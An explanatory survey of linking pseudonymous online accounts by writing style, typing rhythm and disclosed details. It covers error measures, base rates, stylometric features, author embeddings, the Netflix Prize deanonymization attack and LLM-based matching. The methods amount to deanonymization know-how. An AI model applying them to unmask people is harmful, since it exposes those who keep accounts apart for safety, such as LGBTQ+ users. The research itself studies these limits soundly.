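# Linking pseudonymous accounts by writing style, typing rhythm and play patterns

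## What account linking is and how its accuracy is measured

Account linking means deciding whether two online accounts belong to the same person. The accounts are mostly pseudonymous, meaning that each has a lasting name with no public tie to its owner's legal identity. If two accounts share no username, photograph or e-mail address, the evidence has to come from how their owners behave. Writing style is the oldest evidence of this kind. Stylometry measures writing style, usually to decide who wrote a text. Behavioural biometrics identifies people by how they act, such as how they type, move a pointer or play a game.

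Linking accounts means concluding that the same person runs them, which does not by itself reveal who that person is. Suppose someone writes about joinery as "quietmill" and about a chronic illness as "heron_41". An observer could link the two accounts without knowing the person's name. Tying a pseudonymous account or an unsigned text to a named person is a further step, called deanonymization, but one link can be enough to make it possible. If quietmill has ever posted the name of the workshop, the link connects that name to the posts about illness.

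### Why people keep separate accounts

Most reasons for having multiple accounts are ordinary. *Managing multiple accounts for identity construction on Instagram* (2026), a survey of 408 users, describes using several accounts as a common way to show different things to different audiences and to manage privacy. Hogan's *K-Pop Fans' Main and Priv Accounts* (2025) studies fans of Korean pop music who run a public "main" account and a protected "priv" account on Twitter at the same time.

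Reddit, a large discussion site, gives its users a pseudonym but no formal way to post anonymously, so many open a "throwaway", a temporary account with no visible connection to their usual one. Guo and Caine (2025) explain in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* that people use throwaways to share secrets or discuss sensitive matters such as mental health, and then abandon the account. Some also use them to misbehave. In moderation logs from 340 Reddit communities, Guo and Caine found that throwaway posts were more likely than others to break the rules, and that moderators removed more of them.

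Keeping accounts separate is very important for some people. *A Longitudinal Study on the Attitudes of Gay Men in Beijing* (2025) uses "context collapse" to describe a platform merging audiences that were once separate, such as relatives, colleagues and possible partners. This can expose LGBTQ+ people to their family or at work and lead to discrimination. Account linking can merge these audiences even when the account owner has deliberately kept them apart.

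### What an observer can see

Anyone can read the posts on a public forum, often going back years, and can usually see the date of each post and the community it appeared in.

Some game sites also publish their data freely. Lichess, an online chess site, offers a free download of every standard rated game played since January 2013, nearly 7.95 billion by June 2026. Each record gives the two account names, their ratings, the date and time, and every move. Since April 2017 the records have also included clock readings to the second, which show how long a player thought about each move.

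A published post does not show its author's typing rhythm, which only the site or a script running on its pages can record. The usual method is an event listener, code that the browser runs whenever something happens on the page, such as a key being pressed. *Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) used a specially equipped browser to examine about 15,000 websites sampled from the million most popular. On 38.52% of them, scripts from outside companies had installed listeners for keystrokes, and on at least 3.18% the scripts sent the captured input to an outside server. The study concerned typed content, such as e-mail addresses, and did not count how many companies stored the timing, but a listener that runs at each key press and release can time both. A company with scripts on two forums could therefore have both the text and the typing rhythm of accounts on each, while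 a stranger comparing those accounts has only the text.

### Verification, identification and their errors

Verification is the narrower task of deciding whether two samples share an owner. Identification starts from one account, the query account, and searches a candidate pool for another account with the same owner. The pool may hold a hundred accounts or a hundred million. *Description of Metrics For the Evaluation of Biometric Performance*, from BEAT, a project on testing biometric systems, divides identification into closed-set and open-set tests. In a closed-set test, the pool always contains the true match. In an open-set test, the true match may be absent, in which case the right answer is to offer no match.

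The difference is easy to overlook because a closed-set test doesn't measure how often a system names a match when none exists. Face recognition has the same problem. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) notes that most academic work on face recognition is closed-set although real searches are open-set, and that searches for people whose pictures were not in the database have led to false arrests. Similarly, the owner of heron_41 may have no account on the site that an observer searches.

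Most methods, whatever the signal, compute a similarity score for a pair of samples and accept the pair as coming from the same person if the score passes a threshold. To test such a method, researchers score many pairs from the same person and many from different people. NIST, the US standards institute, describes two error rates that come from these scores. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

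At some threshold between lax and strict, the two error rates are equal, and their shared value is called the equal error rate. If a system wrongly accepts 30 of 1,000 different-owner pairs and wrongly rejects 30 of 1,000 same-owner pairs at the same threshold, its equal error rate is 3%. Papers on typing rhythm routinely report this figure. It is useful for comparing two methods on the same data, but hardly anyone would choose to run a system at that threshold. NIST's *IREX 10*, an evaluation of iris recognition, dropped the measure for that reason, and its guidance adds that no single number can fully describe a biometric system's accuracy.

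For identification, precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of the system's proposed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that it finds. If 200 query accounts have a match in the pool and a system proposes 120 matches, 90 of them correct, its precision is 75% (90 of 120) and its recall is 45% (90 of 200). Abstaining more often usually raises precision but lowers recall, so many studies fix one and report the other, as in "recall at 90% precision".

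Another common measure is the rank-one hit rate, the share of queries for which the top-scoring candidate is correct. It uses no threshold and does not allow the system to abstain. NIST considers it relevant when a human reviewer always checks the candidates, which would not happen in an automated search of a whole forum.

### The base rate

Precision also depends on a quantity that no improvement to the method can change. This is the base rate, the share of query accounts that have any true match in the candidate pool. Write it as π, and add three rates that belong to the method:

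- T is the recall: the share of accounts with a match for which the system guesses correctly.
- M is the share of accounts with a match for which the system guesses wrongly.
- F is the share of accounts without a match for which the system guesses at all.

Then, in a formula that Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) derive in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*,

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

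Of all query accounts, a share πT receives a right guess, and a share πM receives a wrong guess even though the right answer was in the pool. A further share, 1 − π, has no right answer in the pool, so every guess about those accounts is wrong, which adds errors equal to (1 − π)F of all query accounts. Precision is the number of right guesses divided by the total number of guesses.

A system with T = 0.5, M = 0.02 and F = 0.01 finds half of the true matches and wrongly names a match for only one in a hundred of the accounts that have none. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 query accounts.

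| Base rate (π) | Right guesses | Wrong guesses, match in pool | Wrong guesses, no match in pool | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 96% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 100 | 50 | 94% |
| 10% | 500 | 20 | 90 | 82% |
| 1% | 50 | 2 | 99 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.2 | 99.9 | 5% |

Every row describes the same system with the same recall. At a base rate of 100%, about 96% of its matches are correct. At 1%, about a third are, because the system makes 99 false matches among the 9,900 accounts without a match and only 50 true ones among the 100 accounts with a match. To raise precision to 90% at that base rate, F would have to fall from one in 100 to roughly one in 2,800.

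A closed-set test fixes π at 1, which makes the last term of the formula zero. The precision it measures is therefore the highest that the same system could reach on the same pool, and it gives no information about F. Outside a test, the observer seldom knows π, because nobody publishes the share of one forum's members who also write on another under a different name. π can be high in special cases, such as when a member of a small community has announced a return under a new name, but it is presumably low for a random account checked against a random site.

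### From one comparison to a large pool

A larger candidate pool also produces more false matches, even if the error rate stays the same. A verification system with an equal error rate of 3% may be good enough for a single disputed pair. But if it compares one query account with 10,000 candidates at the same threshold, it will falsely accept about 300 of them (0.03 × 10,000). The true match, if there is one, has a 97% chance of being accepted too, but only a higher score might distinguish it from the false matches. A stricter threshold would shorten the list, but the equal error rate doesn't show how many true matches would be lost.

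NIST gives the chance that a search produces at least one false match as 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate of a single comparison and N is the number of people in the pool. With f at 3% and N at 10,000, a false match is almost certain. With f at one in 10,000, which NIST elsewhere suggests for unlocking a phone, the chance is still 63%. Keeping it to 1% requires an f of about one in a million. The common shortcut N × f works only when f is far below 1/N. In the phone example, it would give 100% instead of 63%.

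The formula assumes that a search is a series of independent one-to-one comparisons. NIST points out that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work like that, and their errors have to come from actual trials on large pools. (The vocabulary is a trap here as well. NIST's false match rate counts single comparisons between different people, whereas Lermen and colleagues use the same term for M, which counts whole searches.)

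Measured accuracy can fall sharply when the pool of candidate accounts is realistic. *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (Goga, Loiseau and colleagues, 2015) linked Twitter accounts to Facebook accounts by name, username, location, photograph and friends. The study first used a random sample, as earlier papers had, of 850 people with an account on each site. Recall was above 90% at 95% precision. To imitate a search of all of Facebook, the study then replaced the random strangers with Facebook profiles whose names resembled that of the person sought, an average of 320 for each Twitter account. Recall fell to 19% at the same precision. A version of the method that assumed at most one true match per person reached 29%, and human workers under similar conditions reached 40%.

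The random sample had been too easy because it contained hardly any lookalikes. For 60% of the Twitter accounts, some unrelated Facebook profile had exactly the same real name. Goga and colleagues generalized this point. For a single trait, recall depends on whether the trait is visible on both accounts and whether the owner uses it consistently, and neither changes as the pool grows. But a larger pool lowers D, the probability that no unrelated profile is similar enough to pass the threshold. If each person has at most one true match, precision can be no higher than R / (R + 1 − D), where R is the recall. With R at 0.5, a D of 0.99 allows a precision of 98%, and a D of 0.4 allows about 45%.

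These percentages are a decade old and describe profile fields rather than habits, so they do not transfer to writing or play. The same mechanism still applies. A fondness for semicolons or for one chess opening may single a person out among 100 accounts but be common among a million.

### How researchers obtain known answers

All these measures require knowing which accounts belong to the same person, and people who keep their accounts separate do not usually disclose this. Researchers get around this problem in two main ways.

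One source of known matches is links that people have published themselves. Some members of Hacker News, a technology forum, give the address of their LinkedIn page in their forum profile. Lermen and colleagues collected 987 such LinkedIn profiles, removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum side, and tested whether a system could match the profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on the forum. These links are reliable, and they connect accounts on two real, quite different sites. But people who publish a link are not hiding, and they probably disclose more in general. Goga and colleagues compared a set of self-declared links with a set they had built from a broad list of e-mail addresses. In the self-declared set, 96% of the Twitter users had a profile photograph, against 69% in the other. Recall on volunteers is therefore likely to overstate recall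 on people who are careful about what they disclose. Removing identifiers adds further uncertainty, since a missed identifier makes the test too easy and deleting too much removes clues that a real pseudonymous user would have left.

The other way is to split one account in two and treat the halves as separate accounts. Lermen and colleagues split accounts by time, with at least 100 comments on each side and a year's gap between them. They also split them by community, comparing what 9,781 Reddit users wrote in the main film forum with what they wrote in five smaller ones. Splitting produces thousands of pairs that are known to match, with little effort. It also simplifies open-set tests, because the researcher can create a query account with no match by leaving its other half out of the pool.

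But two halves of one account share a name, a reputation and usually a purpose, while people often create a real second account to be someone else, so testing on split accounts biases recall upwards. The selection of users can raise it further. The film test, for example, kept only users who had mentioned at least one of the same films in both halves. Requiring a lot of text can also raise recall. Guo and Caine cite earlier research that found people use 96.3% of Reddit throwaways three times or fewer, so a test that requires 100 comments in each half is a poor guide to recall on those accounts. Splitting an account by time biases recall downwards in one respect, because jobs and interests change over a year, while someone who runs two accounts in parallel has the same week's news and worries in both.

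Lermen and colleagues concede that their recall may be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to real accounts, since a well-calibrated system has no reason to guess wrongly more often on an average profile, but they did not measure this. The Twitter and Facebook experiment suggests that the rate will carry over only if the test pool is as full of similar people as the real one. A smaller error makes systems look worse than they are. If someone in the pool has a second account that the researchers don't know about, a correct match to it is counted as false.

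Recall cannot be calculated when the full set of correct links is unknown. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested AI agents on two well-known data releases, film ratings from Netflix and search histories from AOL. Each Netflix test case came from one user in the pool, so a success rate was easy to compute. Nobody knows how many of the AOL search histories could lead to a person, and the study reports only a count of the links that public evidence could confirm.

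## Measuring writing style with counted features and trained networks

A stylometric method turns each account's text into a list of numbers and then measures the distance between lists. For decades researchers chose which features to measure, mostly counts of words, characters and punctuation marks. Most new methods instead train a neural network to produce the list from examples. Counted features are easier to understand and still outperform trained networks under some conditions.

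### What researchers count

Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "of", "but" and "she". They are so common that even a modest sample of text gives usable rates. In *Authorship identification under domain shift*, Wang (2023) describes an experiment by Baayen and colleagues in which eight Dutch students each wrote nine texts on set topics in three genres. Using the rates of 60 function words, a program correctly identified which of two students wrote a text 81.5% of the time. With 50 function words and eight punctuation marks, it was right 88.1% of the time.

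Character n-grams are runs of n consecutive characters. The phrase "not quite" contains the three-character runs "not", "ot_", "t_q", "_qu", "qui", "uit" and "ite", where the underscore stands for a space. Counting these runs captures word endings, spelling and punctuation without a dictionary. It also captures some subject matter, since "bio" is common in discussions of biology. In 2015, Sapkota and colleagues sorted three-character runs by their position. According to Wang, the runs at the edges of words and those containing punctuation did at least as well across topics as the full set, with about a third fewer features.

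Punctuation provides additional evidence of authorship. When Grieve tested 39 kinds of measurement on forty British newspaper columnists, adding punctuation to a list of common words raised accuracy from 45% to 61%. Spelling and formatting give rarer but more striking clues, such as a choice between "e-mail" and "email", "4get", a row of exclamation marks, or a habitually missing word. However, a short text may contain none of its writer's usual quirks.

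A parser measures sentence structure by labeling each word's part of speech and working out how the phrases nest. Wang finds mixed evidence that sentence structure helps identify authors. In a study by Raghavan and colleagues, grammar-based models reached 78 to 87% accuracy on poems about varied subjects, against 56% for a word-based model. Sundararajan and Woodard got the opposite result on newspaper columns, where a grammar model identified 24% of authors across topics and a character model identified 70%. Parsers also fail on slang and sentence fragments, which make up much forum writing.

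Most large studies combine these families. Writeprints, a feature set that Abbasi and Chen published in 2008, covers words, punctuation, grammar and layout, and researchers still use versions of it.

### Why small habits survive a change of subject

In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of "since" and "because". The two words are nearly interchangeable, but people use them in different proportions. One such preference typically reveals less about who is writing than the answer to a yes-or-no question, but many together make up a profile.

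Function words are useful because writers use them whatever the subject. An essay on dovetail joints and a post about a hospital appointment share few nouns, but both need "the", "of" and "but". *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (Iakovlev and Littvay, 2026) points out that writers also find it hard to control these choices consistently. The study compared the three-character sequences in reports that named analysts had written for the US Congress. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, reports by the same analyst on different topics averaged 0.83, while reports by different analysts on the same topic averaged 0.72. However, these are long, formal documents, and with an average gap of 0.11, many pairs by different analysts could still score higher than pairs by the same analyst.

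Function words also vary with subject matter. Mikros and Argiri compared two Greek journalists who both wrote about culture and politics, and found that four of the ten frequent function words they examined varied significantly with the topic. When they kept only 22 measurements that seemed neutral, a program could no longer identify the topic (49% accuracy, no better than chance), but its accuracy in telling the journalists apart fell only from 96% to 93%. Wang concludes that no kind of feature is inherently independent of topic. How researchers encode, compare and test a feature matters as much as what kind it is.

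### Burrows's Delta

Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, is the classic way to compare two texts by their common words. For each word i, the method takes the word's rate in a text and subtracts the average rate over a reference collection. It then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate usually varies between texts. The result is a z-score, zᵢ. Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts X and Y over n words:

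Δ(X, Y) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(X) − zᵢ(Y)|

A smaller Delta means a more similar style. Suppose the average rates of "the", "of" and "but" in a forum are 60, 30 and 5 per 1,000 words, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 2. The query account has rates of 70, 25 and 9. Account A has 65, 27 and 8, and account B has 50, 35 and 4. The query's z-score for "the" is (70 − 60) / 10 = 1. The table gives all the z-scores and the differences between them.

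| Word | Query | Account A | Account B | Query–A difference | Query–B difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| of | −1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| but | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **Delta (mean)** | | | | **0.47** | **2.17** |

Account A is much closer to the query. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the most common word from dominating the comparison. In raw rates, "the" would account for 20 of the 35 points separating the query from account B, because people use it so often. After the division, "but" contributes most, because a rate of 9 is unusual for that word.

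Delta only ranks candidates, and a value of 0.47 based on the frequencies of three words would mean almost nothing. Most versions of Delta work best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most frequent words.

Later versions of Delta often replace the average difference with cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of z-scores point in the same direction. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the overall size of the deviations. In the example, the query has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with account A and −0.82 with account B. Evert and colleagues tested many variants on novels in three languages and, Wang reports, traced the improvement in recent versions to the use of cosine similarity. An author's identity seems to lie in the pattern of words used more or less often than average, rather than in how extreme the deviations are.

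### Early searches: blogs, criminal forums and Hacker News

Most early studies had a few dozen or a few hundred candidate authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues raised the number to 100,000 in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012). They reduced each blog post to about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of capitalized words and the number of words that occur only once. To keep subject matter out, they removed signatures and markup, and the only individual words they counted were function words.

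In the main test, three posts were removed from a blog, and a program ranked 100,000 blogs by how likely they were to be the source. Its first guess was right 20% of the time, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. A random guess would be right once in 100,000 tries. Accuracy rose to between 30 and 35% for blogs with 40 to 50 known posts, instead of the average of 20. When the program answered only if its confidence was high, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it identified the right blog in only about 10% of all tests, half as often as before.

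Three posts from the same blog usually share a purpose and tone, so Narayanan and colleagues added a harder test that resembles account linking. From 3.5 million public Google profiles, they collected about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both. They used one blog from a pair as the query and searched for the other among all the remaining blogs. Accuracy fell to about 12%. Allowing the program to abstain raised precision to just over 50% but again halved recall, to about 6%. These figures are best cases because every query had a match in the pool and the owners had made the link public.

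In *Doppelgänger Finder* (2014), Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues studied people with a stronger reason to hide. They used leaked databases from four forums whose members traded stolen cards and hacking tools, in Russian, German and English. The forums banned duplicate accounts because members used them to cheat one another. The messages were short, full of slang and mixed with card numbers and web addresses, which the researchers had to filter out before measuring style.

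Their program compared every pair of accounts and listed the pairs most likely to share an owner. On blogs by people with more than one blog, it reached 90% precision at 94% recall. On the criminal forums, it reached about 85% precision at 82% recall, but the researchers tested it on members who were active on more than one forum under the same e-mail address, and so were not hiding very carefully. A search within the German forum Carders then found at least ten previously unknown pairs and three probable ones, which the researchers checked by hand.

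Afroz and colleagues also tried older methods that others had tested only on accounts split artificially in two. These methods did worse on accounts that people had created separately, which supports the concern about split accounts in the previous section. Such a search also misses most people on the Carders forum, where only 682 of the 8,425 members had written 4,500 words or more.

By 2025, such a search no longer required a research group. Anyone can download Hacker News comments in bulk, and programmers have built public tools that list the accounts whose word use is most similar to that of a given account. Hacker News members discussed one of these tools in April 2025 in the thread *Reproducing Hacker News writing style fingerprinting* (grep_it, 2025). One commenter, who changes accounts every year or two, reported that three of the top four matches were their own old accounts.

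That anecdote shows what is possible for someone with a few years of comments on one site, but it doesn't measure the tool's accuracy. People who recognize their old accounts have something striking to report, and people with only one account can't test the tool, as another commenter complained. Nobody counted how many people the tool failed to match or how often it ranked a stranger's account first.

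### Author embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a sample, so that similar samples get lists that are close together. In an author embedding, samples count as similar if the same person wrote them. The best-known such network is LUAR (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*), which was trained on comments by a million Reddit users. It reads short excerpts from up to 16 of an account's posts and combines them into one list of 512 numbers.

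The method of training is called contrastive learning. At each step the network receives 256 collections of posts, two from each of 128 authors, and computes the cosine similarity between every two collections. For a given collection, let s₊ be its similarity to the other collection by the same author, and let sₖ be its similarity to each of the 255 others in turn. Training adjusts the network to increase

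exp(s₊/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

which is the same-author collection's share of the total. (Strictly, it increases the logarithm of that share.) The share can grow only if the author's two collections move closer together or other authors' collections move away. The constant τ, which Rivera Soto and colleagues set to 0.01, decides how much attention goes to near misses.

If a collection has a similarity of 0.80 to its partner, 0.79 to one stranger and 0.60 to another, the partner's share is about 73%. The first stranger gets almost all of the remaining 27%, and the second gets almost none. Training therefore concentrates on distinguishing authors from the strangers who write most like them. *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (2026) reports that contrasting each text with many other authors worked better than training a network to label pairs of texts as "same" or "different".

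A trained network can convert an account's writing into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, even if the account was not in its training data. Someone searching a forum computes each account's embedding once and then compares any two accounts with a single dot product, so embeddings are well suited to large pools of accounts.

Rivera Soto and colleagues trained separate networks on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, and tested each on all three. The table shows how often the right author was among the top eight candidates. The last column is for a simple program that compares which words two collections share, giving rare words more weight. This program therefore matches mainly by subject.

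| Tested on | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Amazon | Trained on fan fiction | Shared words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 65.6% | 23.7% | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 68.9% | 82.5% | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Fan fiction | 41.6% | 36.4% | 50.9% | 31.4% |

On each of the other sites, the network trained on Reddit performed more than 80% as well as the network specialized for that site. The one trained on fan fiction hardly beat the shared-words program on Reddit. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that Reddit users write about more varied subjects, so a network trained on them can rely less on subject matter to tell them apart. The number of training authors explains only part of the advantage, since expanding the Amazon set from 100,000 authors to 500,000 barely helped.

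Researchers have since changed both what such networks learn from and how they compare accounts. In a 2026 experiment, Kulumba and colleagues compared two networks with the same starting point, data and training objective. One averaged each text into a single list of numbers, while the other kept separate lists for parts of the text and compared them part by part. Wang reports that the right author was among the top 20 in 12% of cases with averaging and in 50% with the part-by-part comparison. Averaging can evidently hide habits that appear in only a few sentences.

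In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues used an embedding to find likely candidates and a large language model to rank them. They trained the language model on examples chosen so that subject matter would not help. On two collections in which the same people wrote in several genres, the system put a correct match in the top eight 22 and 34 percentage points more often than earlier systems did.

AuthBench (2026), the broadest comparison so far, shows that the field is still far from a universal method. Huang and colleagues tested 50 models, without retraining them, on 428,150 documents by 153,825 authors in ten languages and 66 genres. The best model at searching for an author placed the right one in the top five only 26% of the time. The best model at judging whether two documents share an author had an equal error rate of 7.6%. The two figures are compatible because errors that are rare in single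 comparisons add up in a large pool.

### How much text a match needs

The number of posts can matter more than the choice of method. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites a Reddit result from Bao and Carpuat (2024). An attribution system placed the right author among its top eight candidates 2% of the time when given one unmodified comment, and 93% of the time when given 16 comments by the same author. A top-eight list always contains at least seven wrong candidates, so the 93% measures how well the system narrows the search. Even so, a person whose individual comments are nearly untraceable can be easy to find from a modest number of them, which is why some defences now treat an account's posts as a group.

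Simple counting explains much of the rise. Suppose one person uses "but" 9 times per 1,000 words and another uses it 5 times. In a 50-word comment, the expected counts are 0.45 and 0.25, so most comments by either person contain no "but". In 16 comments, or 800 words, the expected counts are 7.2 and 4, with chance variation of about 2 or 3 either way. In 100 comments they are 45 and 25, and the two people's counts rarely overlap. A profile of hundreds of features becomes distinctive with much less text than a single word does, but the rate of each feature becomes steadier in the same way as text accumulates.

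Longer texts help for the same reason. In a German benchmark by Kiefer and colleagues (2026), the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from about 0.78 for texts of 25 words to almost 1 for texts of 900. The 0.78 is weaker than it looks, because a program that always answers "same author" scores 0.67 if half the pairs in a test match. Length can even matter more than a better training method. *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* compares its network, which could process only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, with an older system that processed more. The older system scored higher, at 0.917 to the new one's 0.881.

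A searcher also needs more writing from the account they are trying to match against. In 2017, Shrestha and colleagues trained a network to attribute tweets to one of 50 authors. Wang reports that its accuracy was 54% with 50 known tweets per author and 76% with 1,000. With 1,000 authors and 200 known tweets each, accuracy was 36.5%.

That last drop comes partly from the larger pool of candidates, and accuracy falls as the pool grows even when it is very small. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, used a reduced version of Writeprints to attribute Reddit comments of at least 128 words, with about 5,000 words of known writing per person. Depending on the group of users, average accuracy was roughly 80 to 89% with four candidates and 67 to 76% with sixteen.

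Wyss and Overdorf then removed the true author from the candidates, so every answer had to be wrong. The program tended to pick someone of the same gender, age group or native language as the real author. Someone with a similar style is thus more likely to share the author's background, so a shared background is not independent evidence of a match.

These results are better for established accounts. Most Reddit throwaways have only a few posts, which puts them near the bottom of the range in Bao and Carpuat's experiment.

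### Changes of topic, genre and platform

People often write about different topics and in different ways on their separate accounts. To separate the effects of topic and genre, Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues had 21 students write on six topics in six genres, with every student covering every combination. Wang reports that a program identified the students with 94% accuracy when the topic was missing from its training data, and 82% when the genre was missing.

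Changing platform usually changes a text's genre, length and audience together. In *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) found that standard methods identified 83.5% of authors when the known and unknown texts came from the same platform, but 34.3% when they came from different ones. Adapting the features and the classifier to the change raised this to as much as 70%. The earlier *Blogs and Twitter Feeds* reports the same pattern. Accuracy was 93% among blogs and 99% among Twitter feeds, fell steeply from blogs to Twitter, and recovered to 89% with an adapted method. If an off-the-shelf tool fails to link two accounts on different sites, that is therefore only weak evidence that they are safe from linking.

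Smaller changes of setting also affect writing style. Overdorf and Greenstadt found that the difference between an author's phone tweets and desktop tweets was about 1.4 times the difference among phone tweets. When Iakovlev and Littvay mixed short reports with long ones, some analysts' reports split into separate clusters, but different analysts' reports still did not blend together, so missed matches were a greater risk there than false ones.

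Some writing habits stay more consistent across communities than others. Etli and colleagues studied 4,697 Reddit users who use emoji, and trained and tested their program on different communities. The change of community reduced accuracy by 26.6 percentage points with a classical set of 27 features. Accuracy with twenty features describing emoji use was lower to begin with but hardly fell. Sapkota and colleagues found that, with four known documents per author, taking them from several topics instead of one improved accuracy in all 24 comparisons. An account that covers many subjects therefore makes its owner easier to identify than one that sticks to a single hobby.

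Researchers disagree about what the measurements capture. One view is that each person has their own version of the language, which stays largely the same across situations. Grieve accepts that stylometry works but argued in 2023 that it detects something narrower, the slightly different way each person handles a given kind of writing. For example, two columnists on the same newspaper differed mainly because one told stories and the other explained. If Grieve is right, matching writing from two technical forums is much easier to justify than matching writing from a technical forum to a diary. Wang leaves the question open, and the drop in performance between genres is compatible with both views.

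### When a network learns the subject instead of the style

A network trained to tell authors apart can use any difference between them, and subject matter is often the easiest to find. If one reviewer writes only about action films, a network can identify that reviewer by the word "explosion" without learning anything that would help it recognize the same person's posts about gardening. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) states that no training process guarantees an embedding based on style alone, and that fully separating style from topic may be impossible.

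One way to test whether a network relies on subject matter is to make the subject useless as a clue. In 2022, Wegmann and colleagues used Reddit comments to measure how often a network gave a higher score to a pair by one author than to a pair by two authors, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 79% when the different-author pairs could come from anywhere on Reddit, but 58% when both comments in such a pair came from the same conversation. Most of the network's apparent skill had come from differences in subject. Training on pairs from the same conversation is a partial remedy, because the subject no longer helps the network tell authors apart.

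Other researchers try to remove style and see how well a model still performs. Sawatphol and colleagues tested a model that looks only at content words on a well-known authorship verification test that supposedly changes the topic. It scored 95% on the scale Wegmann and colleagues used, so a high score on this test is poor evidence that a model can recognize style. The result doesn't prove that the test measures only topic, because content words also carry some style, such as a writer's preference for "terrific" over "great".

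The reverse experiment hides the content words. When Zhu and Jurgens did this with Amazon reviews by tens of thousands of people, their network's F1 score fell only from 0.831 to 0.786, so style does carry a signal apart from subject matter. But a model that used only the content words scored 0.795. Either kind of evidence was therefore nearly as good as both together, and readers can't tell from the full score which one the network relied on.

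Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled content most strictly, by using parallel translations of the Bible, which say the same thing in different styles. They first trained a network on examples in which content predicted the right answer. It scored 94.9% on test examples where content still predicted the answer and 55.3% where it did not, with chance at 50%. A second network, trained on examples in which content did not predict the answer, scored 87.4% and 86.7% under the same two conditions. The first network would have scored higher on an ordinary test that did not control for content, although it had learned almost nothing about style.

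So far, networks that are good at finding authors tend to be bad at ignoring subject matter. Wang reports that in a 2026 benchmark by Rivera Soto and colleagues, LUAR led the search task, ranking the right author first 83% of the time, but scored only 0.106 for independence from content. A network trained on pairs from the same conversation scored 0.323 for independence but did much worse at searching, and no model did well at both. Counted features can score higher than a trained network when the subject changes. In a 2025 comparison, a trained network scored 0.87 on a collection with constant topics, against 0.69 for Writeprints features. On a different collection, where the topics changed, the network scored 0.19 and Writeprints 0.29.

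Relying on subject matter sometimes helps to link accounts. It makes it easier to find someone who replaces a banned account and returns to the same arguments, and systems that match people by what they disclose use such clues deliberately. But it can mislead when someone keeps a separate account for each subject. Suppose that a network compares quietmill, who writes about joinery, with every account on a health forum. If the network has learned mostly topics, it may miss heron_41, the same person writing about an illness, and pick out a stranger who happens to mention woodwork.

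## Matching accounts with language models

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on very large amounts of text and can read, write and reason in words. Such models make it practical to match accounts by what their owners disclose, whereas stylometry treats subject matter as a distraction.

Suppose quietmill has mentioned a deaf spaniel, a town with a steam railway and twenty years of building staircases. On the health forum, heron_41 has written about giving up joinery because of illness and about a dog that no longer hears the doorbell. Anyone who read both accounts would suspect they belong to the same person, but hardly anyone would read tens of thousands of accounts to find the pair. Lermen and colleagues, whose precision formula appeared earlier, built a system that automates this reading.

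### The Netflix Prize attack

Lermen and colleagues measure their system against a method that long predates large language models. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could find that subscriber's whole record.

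Their program gives every record a score. For each film that the searcher knows about, a record earns more points the closer its rating and date are to the known ones. The program multiplies the points for film i by a weight,

wᵢ = 1 / log nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 50 ratings therefore counts about three times as much as one with 100,000. The program then compares the best score with the second best, and offers a match only if the gap is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. This rule allows it to abstain. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the true record and ran the search again, the program usually reported that there was no match.

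The program could single out 99% of records using eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days. It could single out 68% using only two ratings and dates accurate to within three days. So little information is enough because most subscribers' records don't closely resemble any others in the data.

Those percentages come from simulated knowledge, which Narayanan and Shmatikov drew from the Netflix records themselves. They also tried real public ratings by a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website. Two users each matched a Netflix record, with the best score 28 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up for one and 15 for the other. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than 2. The two matches are convincing, but the trial was too small to show how many IMDb users the method could find.

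Language models do not greatly improve on this attack when the data are already in a table. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* repeated the test with pools of 1,000 Netflix records. With eight noisy ratings, the old method found the right record about 98% of the time, which left little room for improvement. With two ratings, it found the right record 56 to 60% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and only 53% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. The old method's main limitation is that both datasets must contain the same kind of entries, which forum posts do not.

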